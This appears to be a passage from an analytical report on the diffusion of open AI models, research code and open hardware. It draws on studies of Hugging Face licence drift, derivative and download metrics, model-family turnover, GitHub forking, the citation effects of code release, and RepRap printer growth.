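The declared licence changed in about 48,000 (14.98 per cent) of 320,065 links between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from earlier to later in the list, and 84 per cent did. Most licences near the start, such as Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences, restrict what users may do. None of the last eight is a company's own licence, and most allow commercial use. The Gemma licence requires people who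 pass on a derivative to include the agreement, but models under it most often had children labelled Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition.

The order generally runs toward fewer restrictions, although a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use comes after both MIT and Apache-2.0. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness would produce some of the same changes, since the Hub doesn't check whether a child's label is compatible with its parent's licence. A new label doesn't generally cancel the original developer's terms, but someone who reads only the derivative's page may never learn about them. Developers who rely on a licence to rule out certain uses will probably find that some derivatives omit the notice.

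Model cards also tend to get shorter from parent to child. When both models had a card, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, roughly half the length of its parent's. A short card can be adequate if it links to a full description of the original. But a reader who starts several generations down has to follow the links back through each parent, and some of the parents may have been deleted.

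Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the ones they keep or add tend to include English. The declared task changes on 23 per cent of links, for instance from generating text to classifying it. Many of these changes reflect specialisation. A developer who adapts a multilingual model for English customer service has no reason to list Korean, even if the model can still write it.

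### Which derivatives become new starting points

Two derivatives in the Granite tree attracted further work, and 16 didn't. To find models like those two across the Hub, Wei and colleagues adapted an index from research on papers and patents. In that research, a paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it was based on.

Their Model Disruption Index covers the 90 days after a model's release. X is the number of new models derived from it but not from its parent, Z is the number derived from its parent but not from it, and Y is the number derived from both. The index is

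MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that new work has moved to the derivative, and a score near −1 means that it has stayed with the parent. In the researchers' example, three new models build on the derivative, two on its parent and one on both, which gives (3 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.17. Granite's base model had 18 direct children, so one of its fine-tunes could be competing with at most 17 others. With 18 new derivatives of its own within 90 days, it would be sure of a positive score.

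Wei and colleagues scored the 29,286 models that had both a parent and at least one derivative. The mean was −0.53, with the largest cluster near −1, so most developers kept building on the parent even after others had built on a derivative. A small group scored close to 1. Their fitted trend line turned positive at about 149 direct derivatives. Fine-tunes scored highest and adapters lowest. Larger models scored slightly higher, with a median of −0.80 above 10 billion weights and −0.96 below 1 billion, but the typical large model still did not overtake its parent.

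A low score may reflect a popular parent more than a weak derivative. A fine-tune that gains 50 derivatives in 90 days scores −0.6 if its parent gains 200 in the same period, but about 0.67 if its parent gains 10. High scores also go with large numbers of derivatives partly because the formula counts most of those derivatives in X.

Scores near zero are hard to interpret as well. Wei and colleagues take them to mean that developers were split between the parent and the derivative, but a model also scores zero if nobody built on either within 90 days. When the researchers extended the period to as much as 180 days, the cluster around zero shrank and more models scored close to −1, as one would expect if some of the zeros came from a lack of data.

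The index leaves out base models because they have no parent to compete with. A new Qwen base model would therefore get no score even if developers switched to it from Llama for their fine-tuning, which would redirect far more work than a successful fine-tune usually does.

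## How quickly is an open model taken up, and how long does interest last?

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gained more than 13,000 likes on the Hugging Face Hub in the month after its release in August 2026. No earlier model had become popular so fast, according to 凤凰网. It had nearly 19,000 likes after almost three months, and the monthly rate had fallen to roughly a quarter of its first-month level. People can like a model they never run, so comments, downloads and derivatives are better evidence of interest. These keep arriving for very different lengths of time.

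### Discussion fades within weeks

Every model on the Hub has a Community tab, where users ask questions and propose changes to the files. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected all the comments and proposed changes posted in these tabs between 25 May 2022 and 10 December 2024. Only 94,997 of the 1,122,334 models in their data (8.5 per cent) had any discussion. Activity on a model lasted 43.5 days on average, but a few long-running discussions pull up this mean, and activity on most models was much shorter. The average number of participants was just under two.

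To see how interest changes with age, the researchers took models with at least 100 days of activity, aligned them by the date of the first comment, and averaged the number of comments and contributors in each week. Both fell steeply over roughly the first 50 days and then stayed low, and activity on many models stopped entirely.

The method produces part of that drop. Weeks are counted from a model's first comment, so every model has at least one comment in its first week. If people commented on a model at random, at a steady rate of about once every ten weeks, the first week would still average about 1.1 comments and each later week 0.1, which would look like a collapse in interest.

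A second test is less open to this objection. For each model with at least ten contributors, Choksi and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of weeks in which the later week was busier, minus the share in which it was quieter. A model whose activity fell every week would score −1. Models with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3, which means that, if no weeks tie, the later week was quieter in more than 65 per cent of pairs. One guaranteed comment can't produce that result in a discussion among a hundred people. The decline is therefore best established for the most popular models, where it was steepest. By contrast, popular projects in ordinary open-source software tend to last longer.

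The six-week average is probably too low because data collection stopped on 10 December 2024. A model that received its first comment on 1 November could have at most 39 days of recorded activity. Many models were tracked for a similarly short time, since uploaders released about 15 times as many in the last three months of the period as in the first three.

People may keep using a model after they stop commenting on it. Many of the comments that Choksi and colleagues read came from people who were having trouble running a model on their own computers. Once someone has posted a fix, others can use it without commenting. Outsiders also have little to contribute after the first weeks. They can correct the documentation, but they can't improve a finished set of weights line by line as they could a program, and the developer usually puts its computing power into the next model rather than improving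 the old one.

Many of the people who leave one discussion turn up in another. The researchers followed models tagged for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. Comments jumped with each new release, then fell until the next one. Models for finance, role-play and image generation showed the same pattern, which the researchers call nomadic. They compare it to when most of the people behind the office software OpenOffice left to work on a rival copy, LibreOffice. Such upheavals are rare in software, but something similar happens on the Hub about every 50 days. Switching is easier there because someone trying a new model may only have to change the model's name in a settings file, whereas changing web frameworks means rewriting a lot of code.

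The whole Hub had nearly nine times as many comments in the last three months of the study as in the first three. The number of new models grew even faster, so there were fewer comments per new model.

### Downloads continue for months

Raw download totals mostly reflect size. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights have received 83 per cent of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion only 1 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻. Age matters too, because an older model has had longer to accumulate downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, correct for both with a score they call the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

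RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m has received by t days after release. C₁₀(b, t) is a cutoff for its size class b. To set the cutoff, Lambert and Brand take 20 of the most downloaded models in the class and find the tenth-highest download count at the same age. They do this for seven size classes at seven checkpoints, from 7 to 365 days after release. They use the tenth-highest count instead of the average because one very popular model can raise the average about tenfold.

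GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had 429,000 downloads after seven days. The cutoff for models with 100 to 250 billion weights was about 22,400, so its score was 429,000 ÷ 22,400, or about 19.2. The table compares it with two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.1 in the same size class and Kimi K2.5 in the class above. Cumulative downloads are in brackets.

| Days since release | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.1 | Kimi K2.5 |
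|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 19.19 (429,000) | 4.16 (93,000) | 1.64 (100,000) |
| 14 | 10.18 (788,000) | 2.52 (195,000) | 4.14 (463,000) |
| 30 | 13.09 (2.7 million) | 1.19 (246,000) | 6.43 (1.4 million) |
| 60 | 13.68 (6.5 million) | 0.68 (323,000) | 7.66 (5.6 million) |
| 90 | 21.68 (10.3 million) | 0.78 (372,000) | 9.55 (10.4 million) |
| 180 | 20.31 (21.5 million) | – | – |

MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same number of downloads after a week, but by day 90 Kimi had 28 times as many. MiniMax fell from about 13,000 downloads a day in its first week to 1,600 a day in its third month, while Kimi rose from about 14,000 to 160,000. GPT-OSS 120B's downloads doubled from about 61,000 a day in the first week to 124,000 a day in months four to six, though relative to its class it ended close to where it started.

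Downloads of these successful models came in fairly evenly, or moderately early, over the first half-year, and none of the models followed the six-week pattern of the comments. From the 180-day totals that Lambert and Brand give for three models, we can work out that Kimi K2 Thinking reached half of its total around day 57, DeepSeek OCR around day 71 and GPT-OSS 120B around day 94. A model with the same number of downloads every day would reach half on day 90. The launch week supplied only a small part of the total, 2 per cent in the case of GPT-OSS 120B.

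Ten models in the report have scores at both 7 and 90 days, and all but MiniMax M2.1 were on the same side of 1 both times. Their order changed more. The rank correlation with the day-90 scores, which would be 1 if the order were identical, is 0.68 for the day-7 scores and 0.85 for the day-30 scores. This supports Lambert and Brand's view that a ranking is fairly clear after a month, but the sample is small and they chose the ten models as interesting cases.

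Lambert and Brand's data also suggests that low early scores may be misleading. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 at every checkpoint up to day 90, when it had 648,000 downloads. In their snapshot of 23 May 2026, before the model was 180 days old, it had 16 million. If the two figures cover the same files, a model that looked like a failure for three months gained more than 15 million downloads in the next three. A few large automated users or a late wave of interest could explain the increase, but the download count can't distinguish between them.

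The cutoffs also have weaknesses. Lambert and Brand take them from models that turned out to be among the most downloaded in their class, so a model that scores 0.8 is slightly behind the most popular models and can still be above average. They also never let a cutoff fall between checkpoints, even though the tenth-highest download figure can fall when some candidates are too new to have reached the later checkpoint. The cutoff for the 100-to-250-billion-parameter class seems to have stayed at about 475,000 from day 60 to day 90 for this reason. The scores of both models in that class therefore rose in the third month just because they added downloads, although MiniMax M2.1's daily rate was still falling.

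The growth of the Hub is a bigger problem, because a new model has a larger audience than an older one had at the same age. Downloads of the 1,500 or so language models that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, to 2.04 billion. Lambert and Brand recalculate the cutoffs every quarter to correct for this, so scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5.93 in the spring edition with 362,000 downloads after a week. Its successor, GLM-5.3, had 410,000 but scored only 3.39 in September 2026 in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue from the group that Lambert and Brand belong to. If both models are in the largest size class, the seven-day cutoff had roughly doubled, from 61,000 to 121,000.

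### One family replaces another

People who fine-tune models also move on, but usually from one model family to another, over months or years. Lambert and Brand tracked each family's monthly share of new derivatives. They counted models that declare one of the tracked models as their base and have more than five downloads, excluding copies repackaged for home computers.

The French company Mistral led first. Its share peaked at 57 per cent in December 2023 because of Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August. Qwen had 1 per cent in January 2024. Its share began to climb after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, and stayed at 40 per cent or more from May 2025. It reached 69 per cent in February 2026, the last month in the series, so that may not have been the peak. By then Llama was down to 11 per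 cent, and all European developers together, including Mistral, had 4 per cent.

The peaks of Mistral and Llama were eight months apart, and Qwen was still rising 18 months after Llama's peak. Two changes of leader are too few to estimate how long a family typically leads, but they show that a family can lose most of its share of new work in little more than a year. Spam can also distort the monthly figures. Lambert and Brand attribute an early spike in June 2024, when Qwen appeared to take the lead, mostly to mass uploads that their filter missed.

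Downloads followed derivatives after a delay. Llama had its largest share of new derivatives in the second half of 2024 and its largest lead in total downloads in early 2025. Qwen was well ahead in derivatives by May 2025 but didn't pass Llama in total downloads until September, at 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Some of the delay is arithmetic, because a newcomer has to get more downloads than the leader for many months before its total catches up. New derivatives and monthly downloads therefore show a change of leader earlier than total downloads do.

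A falling share can also make a model family look abandoned when most of its users remain. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article from an automated news site, credits each download to whoever made the original base model. On that basis, Meta's language models had 50.7 million downloads a month in September 2025 and 40.8 million a year later, a fall of 19 per cent. The total for all developers grew 2.8-fold over that year, so Meta's share fell from about 16 per cent to 4.6. Most of the fall in share came from the growth of other families, chiefly Qwen.

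### Old models stay in use

Llama's lifetime downloads rose from 323.7 million when Qwen passed it to 476 million six months later, so nearly a third of the total came after it lost the lead. During that time Meta was releasing few new models, and Llama had disappeared from the usage rankings of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models. Llama and Google's Gemma also each kept about 10 per cent of new derivatives.

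People were still making new Llama derivatives in 2026, although the number is uncertain. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* put the total at 27,000 early in the year. In August, Hugging Face published a ratio between Qwen and Llama derivatives that implies a Llama total of about 32,000. If the company counted the same way both times, Llama gained about 5,000 derivatives in roughly half a year, and Qwen gained about 38,000.

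Some models last much longer than Llama has so far, and many of the Hub's most downloaded models date from 2022. Users of the search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, have a good reason not to switch. Different models produce lists of numbers that aren't comparable, so a company that adopts a new model has to process all its documents again. Many other programs have a model's name written into their code and download that model every time they start on a new machine. People can keep using a model in either of these ways without commenting, pressing "like" or publishing anything.

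The Stochastic Parrot counted downloads for September 2026 of models that don't generate text. When the site credited downloads of derivatives to the publishers of the original models, the account nreimers, which published the parent of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 258 million and Google had 199 million.

An older family can also stay in use mainly through other people's copies. In the same month, 70 per cent of the downloads credited to Mistral were of models on other accounts, compared with 38 per cent for Qwen and 8 per cent for OpenAI.

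The evidence on Qwen's derivatives is harder to interpret. Hugging Face's August report, which traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* covers, came out on 14 August, according to Rai. Constellation Research quotes the report's rate as 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. That amounts to 38,000 to 45,000 over the first seven months of 2026, or more than a quarter of the total by August. The pace seems to have held afterwards, because Qwen needed at least 170 new derivatives a day to pass 170,000 by the end of November, assuming that Hugging Face didn't change its counting method.

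Hugging Face concludes that launches alone don't explain Qwen's growth. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would also fit short bursts of interest in successive models. Suppose Alibaba released a new Qwen model every six weeks, and each attracted 200 derivatives a day for six weeks and none after that. The family would still gain 200 a day all year. Alibaba had released more than 460 models by August 2026, so overlapping bursts are plausible. Telling the two explanations apart would require daily counts for each Qwen model, but the published figure is a total for the whole family.

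To anticipate what people will build, a developer or government needs to know whether users keep making derivatives of the same old model or move to each new release. If they stay with the old model, a safeguard missing from it will go on affecting new derivatives for years. If they move, the newest model in the family matters most, and the developer gets a chance every few weeks to change what its users start from.

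### Universities, non-profits and companies

Companies made most of the models discussed so far. *Economies of Open Intelligence* provides the longest record for comparing companies with other developers, covering weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. It also describes a growing group of intermediaries who adapt and compress models that others trained.

According to Hugging Face, companies' share of downloads fell from about 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent. But if a hobbyist uploads a quantized version of Llama, its downloads are counted as the hobbyist's when the count is by uploader. Part of the companies' apparent decline therefore reflects a change in who distributes their models rather than who trains them.

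Among large language models, companies are far ahead of non-profits in downloads. The best-known non-profit developer is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which publishes the training data and code of its OLMo models along with the weights. Lambert and Brand credit it with 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Qwen gained about 617 million from September 2025 to the end of February, a similar period, which makes the ratio about 42 to 1. Lambert and Brand's own comparison gives 64 to 1 because it uses Qwen's lifetime total of 942 million. Non-profit status can't fully explain the gap, since IBM's Granite models had 8.6 million downloads over the same months as Ai2's, and Nvidia's had 30.7 million. Publishing its data and code evidently didn't bring Ai2 anywhere near as many downloads as Qwen.

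Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded language models in each of their seven size classes. Of these 70 models, 67 come from companies and none from universities. The other three are Pythia-160M, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and two InternVL models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

Academic models do much better in lasting discussion. Choksi and colleagues looked for models with sustained communities by counting the different contributors in each week and adding up the weeks. Ten people who return every week for ten weeks score 100, while 50 people who all come in one week score 50. Academic groups had a leading part in four of the eleven models the researchers describe:

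- BLOOM, a multilingual language model from BigScience, an international research collaboration
- Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator from CompVis, a university group in Munich
- ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese and English chat model from Tsinghua University
- Geneformer, a model of gene activity maintained for a consortium of researchers

Five of the others came from companies and two from individuals, one of whom had posted a leaked Mistral model.

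This doesn't prove that academic models last longer, because adding up weeks favours models that were already on the Hub in 2022, such as BLOOM and Stable Diffusion v1-4. It is also hard to separate university models from company models. The start-up Stability AI supplied computing power for Stable Diffusion, and the Tsinghua group behind ChatGLM has close ties to Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

A long discussion can also have little to do with how useful a model is. Llama 3 8B is on the list partly because Meta made people apply for access. One thread about rejected applications drew 53 replies, and in other comments people pointed each other to copies of the weights uploaded by others. On the page for Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech recogniser, one Hugging Face employee wrote 29 per cent of the comments, mostly answering technical questions.

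Geneformer is the strongest evidence for an academic advantage. Its users are biologists with a shared problem, and a new general-purpose chatbot doesn't replace a model trained on gene activity. Its maintainer replied when people asked for the original data and the code behind the published results. Outsiders also contributed substantial technical changes, which is rare on the Hub. Its example suggests that a model keeps its community when it serves a specialised field and someone keeps maintaining it. Universities may be more likely to release such models, but a company could do the same.

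## How far does research code travel through forks and copies?

The fork count that GitHub shows on every public repository is a poor measure of how far code has spread, because it includes copies that nobody changed and leaves out copies that people made without the Fork button. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) reports that GitHub listed 47 million forks of about 5 million original repositories in June 2019. The vast majority of these forks had no activity after they were created and no stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Some people fork a repository just to bookmark it.

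### Three definitions of a fork

Suppose Ana publishes a robot controller on GitHub. Ben presses the Fork button, so GitHub records his copy as a fork of hers. Chloe copies the repository to her computer with Git and uploads it to her own account. GitHub records no link between her copy and Ana's repository, but the copy still contains Ana's commits, the saved changes that make up a repository's history. Dan downloads only the files and starts a new repository with them. His copy has none of Ana's commits, but its first version has exactly the same files and folders as one version of Ana's.

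*Forking Without Clicking* (Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli, 2020) defines three kinds of fork that match these cases. A declared fork is one that the hosting site recorded, like Ben's. Shared-commit forks have at least one commit in common, which also covers Chloe's copy. Shared-tree forks have the same complete set of files and folders at some point in each of their histories, which also covers Dan's. The comparison is quick because Git calculates the identifier of each commit and folder from its contents, so identical contents have identical identifiers.

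The researchers applied all three definitions to 41.4 million non-empty GitHub repositories and counted those with at least one relative.

| Evidence of a fork | Repositories with a relative | Share of all repositories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declared on GitHub | 18.5 million | 44.7% |
| At least one shared commit | 20.1 million | 48.4% |
| An identical file tree | 25.3 million | 61.1% |

GitHub's own records therefore missed between 1.6 million and 6.8 million related repositories. These totals include the originals. Leaving out one repository from each related group gives about 16.1 million, 17.5 million or 22.9 million copies, depending on the definition.

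The broadest definition probably includes some repositories that no developer would call forks. If two strangers start projects from the same template and commit it before changing anything, their repositories will contain identical file trees. Shared commits and file trees also don't show which repository came first, just as comparing weights doesn't show which model came first.

Indirect links cause another error. If B contains code from both A and C, then A and C end up in one group even if they share no code. The largest shared-commit group was 17 times the size of the largest declared group, and the largest shared-tree group was 157 times the size. When Pietri and colleagues instead required every member of a group to share a commit with every other, the group sizes closely matched GitHub's records. That stricter grouping by shared commits is probably the best way to count the copies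 of one project.

### Forks that become separate projects

A hard fork is a fork that its owner develops as an independent project. To find hard forks on GitHub, Zhou and colleagues looked for forks with at least one of five signs of independence, such as a new name, 100 commits of their own or more than a year of development. That gave 63,314 candidates. They then removed several kinds of forks, including coursework, forks with fewer than three stars and forks that had sent much of their work back to the original.

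This left 15,306 hard forks, about one in 3,100 forks on the site. The researchers checked 300 by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes. They couldn't estimate how many hard forks they had missed, and the three-star minimum excludes any that drew little notice.

Of these hard forks, 14,254 started from a project that was still active. The fork outlived the original in 51 per cent of those cases and didn't in 44 per cent, while both were still active in only 5 per cent. A hard fork is thus more often a successor to a project than a second active version of it. Coexistence was more common among the famous forks in an earlier study by Robles and González-Barahona, which found that both projects survived in 43.6 per cent of 220 forks mentioned on Wikipedia.

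Hard forks also tend not to exchange code with the original. The researchers found no commits passing in either direction for about 83 per cent of hard forks that started from an active project, though they would have missed changes that someone copied across as a new commit. A fix in one version may therefore never reach the other. The developers of Marlin, control software for 3D printers, fixed one fault two years after the developers of its hard fork Ultimaker had.

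It is also hard to tell when a fork becomes independent. More than half of the 18 developers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed had meant to contribute to the original project, and split off only after its maintainers rejected or ignored their changes. A count of hard forks in the first weeks after a release would therefore be low, even if many of the new forks later became independent.

### Files copied without a fork

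Programmers often copy just one file from a project. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, measured this with World of Code, an archive of nearly all public repositories across many hosting sites. They first counted each project and its forks as one, which left about 108 million projects. For each of 15.7 billion file versions, they identified the project that saved it first and every project that saved an identical version later.

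About 6.9 per cent of the file versions also appeared in at least one other project, and these were in 22 others on average. About 80 per cent of projects contained at least one file that had appeared earlier in another project. Only exact copies count, so the figures miss cases where a programmer edits a file before saving it or pastes in a few lines. But the method covers files of every kind, so the 80 per cent includes any project that borrowed only an icon or the text of a licence. That makes it a poor measure of how many projects reuse someone else's program code.

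Many copied files come from obscure projects. In a sample of 112 million copied files, 32 per cent came from projects with more than 100 commits and 10 stars, which make up about 1 per cent of all projects. Another 18 per cent came from projects with no stars and fewer than ten commits. Even the large projects took nearly half of their copied files from smaller ones. Anyone who monitors only well-known repositories will therefore miss most of the copying.

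The share of new files that someone copies within two years has been falling since 2006. Programmers may still be reusing as much code, because package managers make copying unnecessary by automatically fetching the libraries a program lists as requirements. In JavaScript the share fell faster from about 2010, when the package manager npm appeared, and levelled off near 7 per cent in 2013. Jahanshahi and colleagues offer the JavaScript case as an illustration, since they didn't test other explanations. The share also varies between languages, from 3 per cent in Kotlin to 18.5 per cent in Perl. In Python, the main language of machine learning, it is 6.4 per cent.

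### Code released with papers

The usual measure of how far research code spreads is how often other researchers cite the paper. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) compared papers with and without code from 2016 to 2021 at NeurIPS (machine learning), ICRA (robotics) and CDC (control engineering). The share of papers with code rose from 27.6 per cent to more than 60 per cent at NeurIPS, and reached almost 5 per cent at ICRA and 2.6 per cent at CDC.

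In every year, the median NeurIPS paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without. The gap was wider among highly cited papers. Four years after publication, the citation count needed to reach the top quarter was still growing by 79 per cent a year for papers with code, but by less than 20 per cent for papers without. The researchers collected citations only once, in August 2022, so these growth rates seem to compare papers from different years rather than follow the same papers over time. Results for robotics and control show the same tendency but are based on very few papers with code.

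Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, studied 55,377 papers from five machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Papers with code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it.

Neither comparison shows that releasing code caused the extra citations. Authors with a strong result have more reason to tidy up and publish their code, and large laboratories may have both more staff to do so and more readers. Authors may also post code because their paper is already popular and people keep asking for it.

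Studies that try to compare like with like report much smaller effects:

- Goyal and colleagues matched papers with similar ones and estimated about 20 per cent more citations after the authors created a GitHub repository, according to *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026).
- *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) puts the advantage at 16 per cent, from 337 papers with code. Before adjustment for the age of the papers, those with code had fewer citations.
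- *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations* (2025), which uses French data, gives 13.5 per cent. An earlier study by the same researchers had found no significant effect.

At BRACIS, a Brazilian AI conference, the citation advantage was not robust once the researchers removed a few heavily cited papers on processing Portuguese. The true effect of releasing code is therefore probably closer to a fifth more citations than to twice as many, although some of these estimates come from fields where researchers share and cite differently than in machine learning. Citations are also only a loose measure of how far code spreads, since a researcher can cite a paper without opening its repository.

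A link in a paper doesn't guarantee that there is code to copy. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined 2,334 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and found a likely code link in 66 per cent. They could download a repository for 48 per cent, and only 38 per cent had code for training or testing the method. Some repositories with thousands of stars contain no code.

The share of papers with training code fell at all five conferences in 2025, for example from 47 to 36 per cent at NeurIPS. Without training code, outsiders may be able to run a method but will struggle to retrain it on their own data. Part of the fall may be temporary, because authors often post code months after a conference and those with 2025 papers had had the least time to do so. The share with either training or testing code was flat at two of the conferences, ICLR and ICML.

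Researchers build on each other's repositories, often without a recorded fork. Of the 10,478 repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded for 2025 papers, 32 per cent credited earlier repositories, compared with 25 per cent for 2021 papers. As with base models, a few sources dominate, with the most credited fifth receiving 81.5 per cent of all credits.

### Rewriting a method from its paper

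A method can also spread when someone reads the paper and writes new code. *From Academia to Software Development* (2019) examines 296 GitHub repositories whose code comments cite academic papers. In the vast majority, the repository owner was not one of the cited paper's authors.

The success of such rewriting depends a good deal on the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues recount that Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5 per cent. He counted a paper as a success if he confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85 per cent. The papers Raff could reproduce also had higher citation rates, according to *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022). If authors who explain their methods well also tend to publish their code, some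 of the apparent benefit of releasing code may therefore come from clear writing.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, can now attempt the same work. Paper2Code, a 2025 system in which several language-model agents generate a repository from a paper alone, scored about 45 per cent on a public benchmark. That score isn't comparable with Raff's, because the papers and the scoring differ, and it measures success rather than time saved. It is also an early result, and the models have improved quickly.

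If agents make it easy to rewrite code, the methods described above will miss more reuse, because rewritten code shares no commits and few identical files with the original. Agents could also inflate fork counts by opening a fork for every small correction they propose. Either change would make fork counts from different years harder to compare, even if the number of people using the code stayed the same.

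### Software that uses a published model

Programs that use an open model usually load it by name, so researchers can use the name to link models to software. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2024), in *PeaTMOSS*, listed 474 combinations of an import and a loading command from 27 Python libraries, then searched GitHub for them. For the most popular libraries, they analysed the structure of the code to discard false matches, such as disabled commands, and read the model's name from the loading command.

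The model could be identified in 15,129 of the 28,575 projects found to load models. These 15,129 projects had 44,337 links to 2,530 models, an average of about three models per project. Many of the other projects probably don't name the model in the loading command, for instance because the program reads the name from a settings file.

The search covered only public projects with at least five stars, so it left out every private product. It also left out nearly all small projects, since only 1.6 per cent of GitHub repositories had three or more stars in 2019. A link shows only that the code names a model, which doesn't prove that anyone runs it.

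Jiang and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2023, when they counted 281,638 models. The Hugging Face Hub had 2.67 million by the end of February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Their approach could still measure how fast models spread into software as well as how far, because Jiang and colleagues saved each project's Git history. An analyst can look up when a model's name first appeared in each project's code and plot its adoption over time.

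## How fast are open robot and machine designs copied?

The spread of RepRap, a 3D printer that can make many of its own parts, is better documented than that of most open machines. RepRap builds objects from layers of melted plastic. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath conceived it in 2005. The project released the designs under a reciprocal licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), so anyone could sell the printer but had to share any improvements. Bowyer hoped owners would print parts for their friends, so that the number of printers would grow like a living population.

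### From four printers to 4,500

Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimate in *RepRap* that the number of printers grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later. They couldn't count the machines directly because anyone could build one without telling them. Sales of the electronics kits that control the printer suggested at least 3,000 machines. Some people made their own electronics, so the researchers raised the total to 4,500, which assumes that about one builder in three did without a kit. They consider this figure conservative.

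Even 3,000 may not be a true minimum, since some buyers probably never finished their printers and others may have bought a second kit as a spare. The total also includes "RepStraps", printers that can make parts for a RepRap but can't make many of their own, such as those sold by the US company MakerBot. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of the 4,500 were RepStraps.

Growth from four machines to 4,500 takes just over ten doublings, or one every three months. De Bruijn (2010) surveyed 386 people in the RepRap community for a master's thesis from the same year, *On the Viability of the Open Source Development Model*, and reported a slower rate, with the community doubling every six months. The two rates are compatible if growth was much faster at the start, and the rough guesses in the RepRap wiki's *RepRap history* suggest that it was. The doubling times below are calculated from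 those guesses, taking "summer" as July and "spring" as April.

| Date | Guessed number of RepRaps | Average doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2007 | 3 | – |
| May 2008 | 100 | 1.6 months |
| Summer 2009 | 400 | 7 months |
| Summer 2010 | 1,500 | 6 months |
| Spring 2011 | 4,000 | 6 months |

These guesses only weakly support de Bruijn's figure, because whoever made them may already have believed that the number doubled every six months. Jones and colleagues also estimated three times as many machines for 2010, though RepStraps may explain part of the gap. The growth rate could still be right if the guesses left out a similar share of machines each year.

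RepRaps spread fastest before they were printing parts for each other. Bath made the earliest sets of parts on a commercial machine. Ian Adkins of the British company Bits from Bytes used one set to make moulds, and began selling cast copies around Christmas 2007, within about nine months of the first working RepRap. Other people cut the parts from wood. The first RepRap made from another RepRap's parts was running on 29 May 2008, when the wiki's guess at the number of machines was already 100.

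Later, some owners did print parts for others, as Bowyer had hoped. Wade Bortz, a Canadian, was the first to sell a complete set, and his customers paid with a case of beer. By spring 2011, one builder known as Nophead had made more than 100 RepRaps for other people, and another had made more than 50. Together, the two accounted for about 4 per cent of the wiki's total.

### Ten more years of doubling

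If the number of machines had kept doubling every six months, it would have doubled 20 times in the ten years after mid-2010. The total would have been

4,500 × 2²⁰ ≈ 4.7 billion,

or about two printers for every three people alive in 2010. Nothing close to that happened. According to *China’s 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale*, an article based on customs data, China exported about 535,000 3D printers of all kinds in 2017 and 5.03 million in 2025. Even nine years of exports at the 2025 level would come to only 45 million, about 1 per cent of the projection. These figures leave out printers sold within China or made elsewhere, but Chinese companies made more than 90 per cent of the entry-level printers shipped worldwide in 2025, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026).

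Printers did become common, though far more slowly. China's exports grew by about 32 per cent a year from 2017 to 2025, doubling roughly every two and a half years. They are still growing: *China Exported 2.46 Million 3D Printers in Four Months* gives a 2026 figure equivalent to more than 7 million a year. De Bruijn's forecast was more modest than 4.7 billion. In a summary of the thesis, *The Viability of Open Design*, de Bruijn thought it feasible that RepRap would overtake the established 3D printing industry in adoption. Cheap desktop printers came to outnumber industrial ones by a wide margin, but most of them were made in factories.

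The number of designs also grew quickly, as anyone could change the RepRap and many people published their own versions. In *RepRap Family Tree*, Emmanuel estimates that there were more than 400 projects between 2006 and 2012. His list of dated designs has 5 for 2008, 10 for 2009, 40 for 2010 and about 100 for 2011. The list also includes "inspired cousins" and other low-cost printers, such as Formlabs printers, so it isn't strictly a list of derivatives. The academic review *Open-design* also reports more than 400 derivatives, but it cites Gilloz (2014), which is probably the same estimate.

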